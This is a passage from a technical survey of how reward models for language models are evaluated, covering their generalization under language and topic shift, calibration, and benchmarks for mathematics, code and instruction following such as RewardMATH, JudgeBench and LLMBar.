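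LeVine and colleagues also damaged the English text to varying degrees by inserting, deleting or replacing words, with a set probability for each word. At 25%, a question about a troubled relationship contains the words "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Accuracy fell as the damage increased, again more for responses than for prompts. Translation lowered accuracy about as much as changing 15% of the words. The team acknowledges that it isn't clear whether the labels still apply at high levels of damage.

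More worryingly, accuracy fell less than expected even when the prompts were completely random. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without the original text, so the model must have been judging the summaries largely without reference to the prompts. Anyone testing a reward model on mathematics can run the same control by swapping each problem for an unrelated one. If accuracy stays well above 50%, the model isn't relying only on whether the solution answers the question.

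Later work has retested the effect of language, but mostly by changing prompts and responses together. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a translated benchmark in 23 languages, found a significant gap between English and the other languages. The gap was smaller for better translations and for languages with more available data. *CroCo* (2026) tested a much newer scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on the same benchmark, and the model beat the older baselines. The newer model is also better in English, so its higher score in other languages doesn't show that the gap has closed.

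*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used the implicit reward of an English DPO model. Accuracy was 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. Translating the responses into English before scoring them made the scores unreliable.

### Explicit reward models against DPO's implicit ones

A policy trained with DPO can serve as a reward model without a scoring layer. To test whether this implicit reward generalizes to new data as well as an explicit, scalar one, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds from three base models on each of the three datasets above. They then tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on the others.

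Explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training set, averaging 76.6% and 76.7% respectively. On other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%, with the explicit models doing better in over 90% of comparisons.

Accuracy falls by about 10 points for explicit models and 13 for implicit ones between familiar and unfamiliar data, although part of the fall comes from noisier test sets. The abstract reports that the implicit models have "a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum drop of 7%", but these figures measure how far they trail the explicit models on unfamiliar data, not how far their own accuracy falls.

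Those datasets differ in prompts, responses and labelling at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To test response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but generated new answers with Llama 3 8B, before and after preference training. They used GPT-4 to label these answers. The implicit model did worse under both shifts.

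None of this training data was about reasoning. On RewardBench, the Gemma-2B models' Reasoning scores depended heavily on the training set. The explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7% when trained on UltraFeedback, but 62.0% and 73.6% when trained on Arena.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. Accuracy is given in percent, averaged over the six models.

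| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

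The second row confirms the earlier result for changed responses. The explicit models' accuracy fell 8.7 points when only the responses changed, which also supports half of what LeVine and colleagues found. There doesn't seem to be a similar retest for prompts alone.

The third row contradicts the earlier work. After training on chat data, the implicit models scored 10 points higher than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, whereas in the 2024 experiment the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 11 points higher on RewardBench's Reasoning section. The base models and training settings differed, and neither paper shows which difference mattered. The rule that explicit models generalise better therefore isn't reliable for reasoning tasks, and both types are worth testing.

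Razin and colleagues attribute implicit models' weakness on changed wording to how the scores are computed. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, so training that raises one response's score tends to raise the scores of others with a similar meaning. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in an answer lowers the probability of "sure" there, so an equally good answer that uses "sure" can get a lower score.

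Another experiment tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet couldn't produce a single correct route.

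The last two rows show that an explicit model can score nearly 99% on RewardBench mathematics and still do no better than guessing on chat and code. It may have learned something specific to mathematics, or only a surface feature that separates right from wrong solutions in both mathematics sets. Either way, a tester could not have used its high score to predict its accuracy on other subjects.

### Jumps between subjects

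Clymer and colleagues found far better transfer with a larger model. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets and fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, Meta's 2023 language model, as a reward model on the training set of each pair. After training on Python problems, it scored 84% on questions about American history, which is 87% of what it could reach with training on history. After training on ordinary Python, it reached 96% of the accuracy it could get on a version with altered syntax by training on that version.

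These results suggest that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The team then wrote test sets in which the answer that follows the instruction differs from the one that sounds normal and helpful. One prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. Reward models often preferred the answer that broke the instruction. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for a wrong one, and answers that repeated common misconceptions.

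Much of the successful transfer may come from a preference for probable text. The team compared the reward model with a rule that picks whichever response the original language model finds more probable. Across all the shifts, the reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct labels on only 66%. Wrong answers tend to be less probable text, so a scorer that favours probable text can appear to understand history. It is less certain that the reward model learned this rule. If it had, its mistakes should have matched the rule's most often where the rule worked well on the training data, but that link was weak.

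A tester can check for this by using probability alone to score the same pairs. Clymer and colleagues include this check in a second measure, $(S-Z)/T$, where $Z$ is the accuracy of the probability rule. If the rule got 75% on the history questions, a reward model that got 84% would have gained only 9 points from its training on code.

The team chose 15 difficult and varied pairs from the 69 as a benchmark, GENIES. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% on these test sets when the training data came from the same source, so the tests aren't too hard for the model. When the training data came from elsewhere, fine-tuning beat the probability rule by 4% on the second measure, out of a possible 48% or so. The best of the other methods finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones. It gained 12% but was still near or below guessing on 6 of the 15.

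Larger models transferred better between subjects but, on average, did no better on the test sets written to expose mistakes. The pattern of successes and failures was similar across sizes, with a correlation of 0.95 between the 13B and 30B models and 0.74 between a 3B model and the 30B one. A developer could therefore use a small model to find out which shifts are likely to cause failures. All of these models date from 2023, and no one seems to have published a rerun of GENIES on current reward models.

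### From easy problems to hard ones

People can label easy problems much more reliably than hard ones, so *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposes training reward models on easy mathematics problems and using them to score solutions to harder ones. It trains some reward models to predict whether the final answer is right, some to judge each step, and some on both kinds of label.

The evidence is mixed on whether the scores remain accurate when tasks are harder than those in training. Clymer and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B reached 75% on hard Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, after training on easy ones. But standard fine-tuning did badly when moving from easy to hard code and from easy to hard general instructions, which is why both shifts are among the 15 in GENIES.

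There is more research on language models that answer problems than on reward models that score the answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data gave models 70–100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard data gave, with signs that this share fell when the difference in difficulty was large. For example, if hard training data raised a model's score from 40% to 60% and easy data raised it from 40% to 56%, the easy data would have given 80% of the improvement.

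*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that training on easy data does not consistently help on harder data. On one collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions also made models worse at easy ones. The two papers' conclusions may differ partly because difficulty is hard to define. The earlier paper found that several reasonable measures of difficulty rank the same questions differently.

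Neither result applies directly to reward models, since checking an answer can be easier than producing one. But both are a good reason to report a reward model's accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, including levels below those in its training data.

### Whether confidence falls along with accuracy

Errors on unfamiliar data do less harm if the reward model's confidence is low when it makes them. The gap between two responses' scores gives a predicted probability that the higher-scored response is better, which serves as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated reward model is right on about 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%.

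Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. The tester sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, usually ten, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs fall in bin $m$. Take 100 pairs in two bins. In the first, 60 pairs have an average confidence of 90%, but the model gets only 48 right, or 80%. In the second, 40 pairs have an average confidence of 60% and the model gets 24 right, also 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

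LeVine and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 14.5% when prompts and responses were both in English. The error fell to 10.8% when they translated only the prompts, but rose to 20.0% when they translated only the responses and 19.8% when they translated both. If the model was overconfident in every bin, translating the responses barely changed its average confidence, from about 87% to about 86%, even though its accuracy fell to 66%.

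When responses were heavily scrambled, the model was guessing, but its calibration was excellent because its confidence had finally dropped too. A low ECE is therefore no evidence of a good reward model. In the GENIES results, which use a related measure, random guessing has a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.37 for standard fine-tuning.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores, using $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$ for a pair with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. This quantity ranks an ordinary and a shifted example correctly 73% of the time for translated responses and 63% for translated prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. These rates are too low for it to be used as a filter. It also depends on the overall level of the scores for a prompt, which the training loss does not constrain.

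*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement of reward-model calibration. It covers the models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The paper converts each set of four scores into probabilities that each response is the best, then computes the expected calibration error (ECE) over every domain except Ties. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the link was weakest for Math and Precise IF. The paper suggests that in these domains one small slip makes a whole response wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well. Repeating the measurement requires exponentiating the scores first, because the formula printed in the appendix divides raw scores by their sum, which doesn't give valid probabilities when some are negative.

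Other recent papers report lower errors but measure them differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a probability for each quality rating, and reduces the ECE on RewardBench from 26.7% for the base model to 5.2%. It groups the ratings into bad, normal and good before computing the error, so the figure isn't comparable with those for pairs.

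*WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.76% on a set of response pairs. It fitted a two-parameter curve from score gaps to confidence on half of the test set, then measured the error on the other half. This simple correction works when labelled examples from the test's own source are available, but it may not work on pairs from a different source.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models that estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. Before correction, the models consistently overestimated this likelihood and could be badly off on harder mathematics. The error was larger on AIME competition problems and when a weaker language model was writing the solution, partly because the reward models don't account for which model will finish the solution. Further training to correct the estimates brought the average error close to zero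 across the language models and datasets in the study.

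## Testing reward models on mathematics, code and logic

Scores on reasoning tests depend heavily on where the wrong answers in the test come from. Reward models at the top of one leaderboard can score as low as random guessing on another test of the same subject.

### How authorship gives the answer away

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, humans wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the two look different. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the human solutions average 219 tokens, because people skip steps they do in their heads, while machine-written solutions average 407. A rule that always picks the shorter solution would probably do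 well on these pairs.

The published scores also suggest that mathematical skill doesn't explain the differences between models on the mathematics pairs. In *RewardBench* (2024), ArmoRM scored 98.7% on these pairs and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small chat model, scored 93.7%. GPT-4, which is much better at mathematics than either, scored only 76.3%. The code pairs lack the surface cue found in the mathematics pairs, because the correct and buggy programs are nearly identical. On the code pairs, GPT-4 beat the Qwen model in all six programming languages, scoring 97–98% against 84–94%.

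*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) suggests another reason for the high scores. Many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the mathematics pairs, so some models may have seen the test material. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions, one small reward model, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, did much worse. They attribute the drop to a preference for short answers, but rewriting would also hurt a model that had memorised the originals.

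### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

The 2024 paper introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark designed so that reward models can't use authorship to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A language model rewrote each correct solution step by step, and several language models supplied nine wrong solutions to the same problem. A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so random guessing would average 10%.

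That rule is strict, so *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit. A correct solution scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/3 if it ranks third.

Reward models score much lower on RewardMATH than on the mathematics part of RewardBench. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on a family of mathematics models and their reward models, contrasts scores above 95% on RewardBench mathematics with scores of around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. The Oasst model ranked near the top of RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which came last on RewardBench among the models compared. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first on RewardMATH.

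Most chat models that rated the solutions scored close to zero on RewardMATH, which is worse than guessing. They gave all ten solutions the same rating, and a tie counts as a failure. Outside the GPT-4 family, a chat model's low score may therefore reflect coarse ratings more than a preference for wrong answers.

### Separating the cue from the number of opponents

RewardMATH changed both the solutions being compared and the number of comparisons. Having to beat nine incorrect solutions instead of one would lower scores even if the solutions were no harder to tell apart, but a model's pairwise accuracy limits how large this effect can be. A reward model that wins 95% of its pairwise comparisons must beat all nine incorrect solutions at least 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 55% of the time. If its score falls from 95% to 30%, the number of incorrect solutions accounts for at most 40 of the 65 points, and harder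 comparisons must account for at least 25. For a model with ArmoRM's 98.7%, the format alone could not push the score below 88%.

Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They built 16 versions of the test from MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, and ran 14 reward models on them. To find out which version was most informative, they also had each reward model choose among up to 1,024 solutions per problem and measured how far its choices differed from a perfect judge's. The table gives r², the share of the variation in this difference that the test scores explain, for solutions from two policies.

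| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r², MetaMath-Mistral-7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

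The top row follows RewardBench's design and the bottom row follows RewardMATH's. Replacing only the human solutions, or only the GPT-4 mistakes, helps little because one side still looks distinctive. Most of the improvement comes from replacing both, which removes that cue and raises r² from 0.03 to 0.82 for the MetaMath policy. Comparing each correct solution with nine incorrect ones instead of one adds another 0.12.

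With 14 reward models, an r² of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.94. The gain from removing the cue is too large to be chance, but the gain from adding wrong solutions could be. The team did not test human solutions against nine wrong ones, so it remains unclear whether adding wrong solutions would help with the cue still present.

Taking all the wrong answers from one model was less reliable than mixing answers from different models. With rewritten correct solutions and the MetaMath policy, r² was 0.50 when Gemma 2 27B supplied the wrong answers and 0.68 when Qwen 1.5 7B did. Even a test with only one wrong answer per problem should draw those answers from many models.

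Kim and colleagues (2024) found that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with how well a policy performs after optimisation, while RewardBench scores barely correlate with it. According to an outside summary of the paper, r² with best-of-N results is above 0.8 for RewardMATH and below 0.13 for RewardBench.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Both answers in each JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so a reward model can't use authorship as a cue. Tan and colleagues collected hard questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer in the same general style, and the label depends on correctness rather than personal preference.

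The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The knowledge questions are exam questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and law. The reasoning questions include zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. The mathematics questions come from competitions, and the coding questions come from programming contests. Scores are in percent.

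| Model | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
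| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The first three are scalar reward models from the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in 2024. The others are chat or reasoning models that compare the two answers in writing. The best reward model scored 64.3%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, has the highest score in the JudgeBench paper. Reasoning models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

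The Skywork reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, but under different scoring rules, so the equal scores don't show that they are equally good judges. A scalar reward model would score 50% by guessing. A chat model sees each pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and loses the point if its verdicts conflict. It would score only 25% by guessing at random and zero by always picking the first answer. Some fine-tuned judges scored far below 50%, including PandaLM at 13%, which probably reflects inconsistency more than a preference for wrong answers. JudgeBench results would be easier to interpret if they included how often a judge's two verdicts agree as well as its accuracy.

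Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort improved its scores more on the reasoning pairs than on the knowledge pairs. On the reasoning pairs, it scored 69.4% at low effort, 86.7% at medium and 89.8% at high. On the knowledge pairs, it scored 63.0%, 62.3% and 67.5%. Extra thinking can help a model solve a zebra puzzle but may not help it recall a fact about contract law.

Using a single model to write the answers creates its own bias. GPT-4o wrote the answers in these pairs, and the questions are ones it finds difficult. To measure the effect, another 270 pairs were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. This suggests that Claude's mistakes were harder to spot in general, and especially hard for Claude. A developer who plans to score a particular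 policy should build test pairs from that policy's answers, because the reward model will have to catch that policy's mistakes.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. An answer checker may reject a correct solution because it gives 0.5 where the reference answer is 1/2. Tan and colleagues also checked the answers with GPT-4o-mini and dropped those where its result differed from the automatic checker's. *AceMath* handles the same problem in training data by ranking solutions with an existing reward model, then keeping those marked correct that score high and those marked wrong that score low. This would be a bad way to build a test, because it removes the pairs on which reward models are most likely to fail.

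### The correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark meant to predict how well a language model will do after RLHF. Half of it uses human preferences, and the other half tests correctness using answers that a program can verify. According to *S2J* (2025), the sources for the correctness half include MMLU-Pro (exam questions), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MBPP Plus (short Python programs).

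LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post by the benchmark's developers, explains why they avoided two common shortcuts, labelling answers with a language-model judge and making wrong answers by altering good ones. The judge's labels carry its biases, even if people check them afterwards. Altered answers don't resemble those a reward model sees in training, a problem that affects RewardBench's code pairs and the inserted factual errors in RewardBench 2.

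PPE's correctness labels come from existing answer keys, so a tester can extend the method to any subject that has one. Accuracy on each source is more useful than the average, because the sources differ a good deal and a reward model that recognises a wrong integral may not recognise a wrong answer in organic chemistry.

### Libra Bench and answers from reasoning models

JudgeBench's answers come from GPT-4o, which doesn't generate long reasoning before answering. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that older benchmarks lack both hard questions and answers from reasoning models. Their benchmark, Libra Bench, has 3,740 samples from five such models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The problems are those at the hardest level of MATH-500 and those from two years of the AIME. The paper gives a total of 204 problems, but its breakdown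 adds up to 194.

The judge sees one solution at a time and decides whether it is correct. Each of the five models contributes equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and recognising which model wrote a solution doesn't help. The team removed the models' long private reasoning and kept only the final write-up.

Judges that don't think before answering scored between 55.1% and 69.1%. Thinking judges scored between 73.7% and 78.7%, not counting those the team trained itself. JudgeBench shows a similar advantage for reasoning models on mathematics and logic.

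The size of the benefit from thinking is less certain than the total of 3,740 samples suggests. Of these, 2,400 come from 60 AIME problems, about 40 per problem, and a judge's error about one problem may cause it to misjudge many of that problem's samples. If every sample were independent, the margin of error on a score of 75% would be about 1.4 points. If the judge always got either all or none of a problem's samples right, the margin would be 7 or 8 points. The true margin is somewhere in between.

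Libra Bench's format puts scalar reward models at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues had to use one cut-off for all problems and these models aren't trained to score different problems on the same scale. They chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself, which inflates the result a little. Similarly, they tried several prompts for generative judges and reported the best score. A scalar model that does badly on Libra Bench could still rank several solutions to one problem well, which is all that best-of-N sampling requires.

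All of these mathematics tests depend on a final answer that a program or person can compare with a key. A proof has no such answer, because the question states its conclusion and only the steps can be wrong. Good scores on RewardMATH or Libra Bench are therefore weak evidence of how well a model judges proofs, since it can do well on either by working out the final number and comparing it with the one in the response. *Proof-RM*, a 2026 paper, proposes a reward model for mathematical proofs.

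### Why small bugs can be easy and whole programs hard

Small errors in code are among the easiest for reward models to detect on RewardBench, even though a wrong program may differ from a correct one by a single character, such as "<" where the task needs "<=". ArmoRM scored between 92.1% (Rust) and 98.2% (Java) on the code pairs. Another reward model, built on Mistral 7B, scored between 90% and 95% in every programming language but only 55.7% on the mathematics pairs. Each language has 164 tasks, so differences of 3 or 4 points between languages may be due to chance.

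The coding pairs in JudgeBench are much harder. Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested got 21 of 42 pairs right, and the fifth got 23. These results show no sign of skill, though the margin of error of 15 points means they don't rule out some. o3-mini at high effort got all 42 right by reading the programs, so the pairs contain enough information to identify the correct program.

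One likely reason for the difference is how the bugs arose. RewardBench's programs are short functions, and a bug inserted into working code can stand out as unlikely text. A reward model that favours probable text could detect it without following what the program does. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote the incorrect programs while trying to solve contest problems, so each line looks natural. The approach may fail only on an empty list or a very large input, and finding that fault means tracing the program step by step.

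*RM-Bench* (2024), which also varies the style of the answers, found that mathematics and code were the hardest areas for the reward models of the time. Average accuracy barely exceeded the 50% expected from guessing, and it fell below that level on the hard items. Accuracy below guessing means that some feature of the wrong answers leads the reward model to score them higher.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their recommendations for mathematics tests also work for code. They used the tasks behind RewardBench's code pairs but collected three correct and three wrong programs per task from five language models, running tests to label each one automatically. They compared each correct program with each wrong one and averaged the nine results. Across nine reward models, these scores predicted best-of-16 results on a separate set of Python problems better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did.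 Nine models is a small sample, but the automatic labelling makes the method easy to repeat.

### Judging problems that the base model cannot solve

Developers want to use a reward model on problems too hard for the language model it was built from. Whether this works depends on how closely the ability to judge a solution tracks the ability to find one.

*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared how well eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families solve math problems with how well they judge solutions. Their scores on MATH, used to measure solving, had a correlation of 0.83 with their scores on RewardMATH, used to measure judging. The paper concludes from this that a strong reasoner can serve as a strong reward model without further training.

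With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.30 to 0.97. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the models are independent when they come from only two families. Larger and newer models also tend to be better at most things, so solving and judging scores would correlate across models even if judging didn't depend on solving. The result doesn't show that a given model misjudges the specific problems it can't solve. The models were also used as judges without reward-model training, and such training might weaken the link.

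Tan and colleagues compared how well four language models solved the JudgeBench questions with how well they judged the answers. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | Overall: solving | Overall: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
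| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

The overall scores for judging and solving are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But all four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and better at solving coding problems than at judging them. The overall scores are close partly because of how many questions each subject has.

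Judging mathematics may be easier than solving it because the candidate answers help. A model that can't solve a cubic equation may still be able to substitute x = 3 and check whether the result is zero. Two conflicting answers also show where to look for a mistake. With code, a solver can write the program in the way it finds simplest, while a judge has to follow someone else's. *S2J* studies the gap between solving and judging in generative reward models and proposes a way to narrow it.

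These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since someone who guesses will almost never solve a contest problem but will sometimes pick the right answer of two. The choice of questions also keeps GPT-4o's solving score away from 0% and 100%, because the benchmark includes only questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Trained reward models offer some evidence that judging can go beyond the base model's abilities. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a chat judge. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a small specialised model can judge a stronger one. Part of the 21-point gap comes from the scoring rules, because only the chat judge loses points for conflicting verdicts. The Skywork model also did no better than guessing on coding.

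In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, the model recognised correct routes almost perfectly though it never produced one, which makes it a clearer case of judging without solving. But checking a route takes only a few simple steps, unlike checking a long counting argument. The proposal in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* to train reward models on easy problems also assumes that checking is easier than solving.

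A tester can have the base model attempt every problem in the test, then report the reward model's accuracy separately for the problems the base model solved and those it didn't. Suppose a test has one pair of answers for each of 200 problems. The base model solves 120 of them, and the reward model is right on 90% of the pairs from those problems and 55% of the pairs from the other 80. Its overall accuracy is 76%, even though it may be doing no better than chance on the problems the base model couldn't solve. With only 80 pairs, the margin of error on the 55% is 11 points, so the test would need several hundred more unsolved problems to tell whether that figure is better than chance.

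## Testing reward models on following instructions

Suppose a user asks, "What do bees eat? Answer without the letter u." One response is "Bees feed on nectar, a sugary fluid that gives them energy, and on pollen, which supplies protein." Another is "Bees eat nectar and pollen." The first is fuller and better written, but it contains three u's. The second obeys the instruction, so a reward model should score it higher.

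Reward models seldom learn from ordinary preference data to choose a response that follows instructions over one that is better written. Stronger language models tend both to write better and to follow instructions more closely. In most pairs, the better-written response therefore also follows instructions better, and a reward model can fit the labels by scoring the writing alone. To learn the difference, it needs pairs in which the better-written response breaks an instruction. Such pairs are probably rare, because few chat prompts contain an exact constraint. Even when a prompt does, a labeller who doesn't check the constraint may choose the more fluent response.

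The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on general preference data were weak at judging whether responses followed precise instructions. On Precise IF, the RewardBench 2 section that tests this, the best scores for 18 combinations of base model and dataset ranged from 31.9% to 45.0%, where guessing gives 25%. A larger base model didn't help. With the same data, Llama 70B scored 41.9% and Llama 8B scored 44.4%.

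### Good answers to a different question

LLMBar, a set of 419 preference pairs from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), is designed to separate following instructions from writing well. RewardBench uses all of it in its Chat Hard section. The 100 "natural" pairs are ordinary chat comparisons, and the other 319 are adversarial, with a wrong response meant to look attractive.

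Each example in Neighbor, the largest adversarial group, starts with two closely related instructions, such as "List three uses of vinegar in cooking" and "List three uses of vinegar in cleaning". A weaker language model answers the first instruction, and a stronger one answers the second. The test then presents both as answers to the first instruction, so the correct choice is the weaker model's plain list of cooking uses rather than the stronger model's polished list of cleaning uses.

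GPTInst is similar, except that GPT-4 writes the related instruction. For GPTOut, GPT-4 writes an unhelpful response directly. People put together the Manual pairs. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, that Lambert and colleagues reported in 2024.

| Model | Natural (100 pairs) | Neighbor (134) | GPTInst (92) | GPTOut (47) | Manual (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
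| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 85.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 53.2 | 43.5 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 80.0 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 28.3 |

Starling-RM-34B ordered 91 of the 100 natural pairs correctly but only 42 of the 134 Neighbor pairs. Guessing would get about 67 of the Neighbor pairs right and would almost never score as low as 42, while reversing all the model's choices would give 69%. As on RM-Bench's hard items, some feature of the wrong answers must be raising the scores the reward model gives them.

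The most obvious explanation for the 31% score is a preference for polished writing, since the stronger model wrote the wrong answer in each pair. A reward model that detected the mismatch with the instruction in 31% of pairs, and picked the more polished response in the rest, would score 31%. The same preference would help it on natural pairs, where the more polished response is usually the better one. A score of 50% would have been less informative, because a model that had learned nothing relevant could also get it.

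Testers can check this explanation by scoring the same two responses under the neighbouring instruction, where the polished response is correct. If a reward model is 31% accurate under the original instructions and 95% accurate under the neighbouring ones, it is mostly ranking the responses without regard to the prompt.

The chat model Qwen1.5-14B, scored through DPO's implicit reward, shows the opposite pattern from Starling. It did best in the table on Neighbor, which tests whether a model can tell which question an answer belongs to, but worst on natural pairs, so a tester who looked only at natural pairs would have rejected it.

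These results are from 2024, and newer models do much better. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested several on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model, scored 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general chat model from Google, scored 88.7%. By comparison, Starling-RM-34B averaged 43% and ArmoRM averaged 71%. Wen and colleagues describe LLMBar as approaching saturation.

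Reward models are still worse at judging whether a response meets exact constraints than whether it stays on the question. The same Skywork model is nearly perfect on RewardBench 2's Focus section, which follows LLMBar's method, but gets about two thirds of the Precise IF items right.

### What a program can and cannot check

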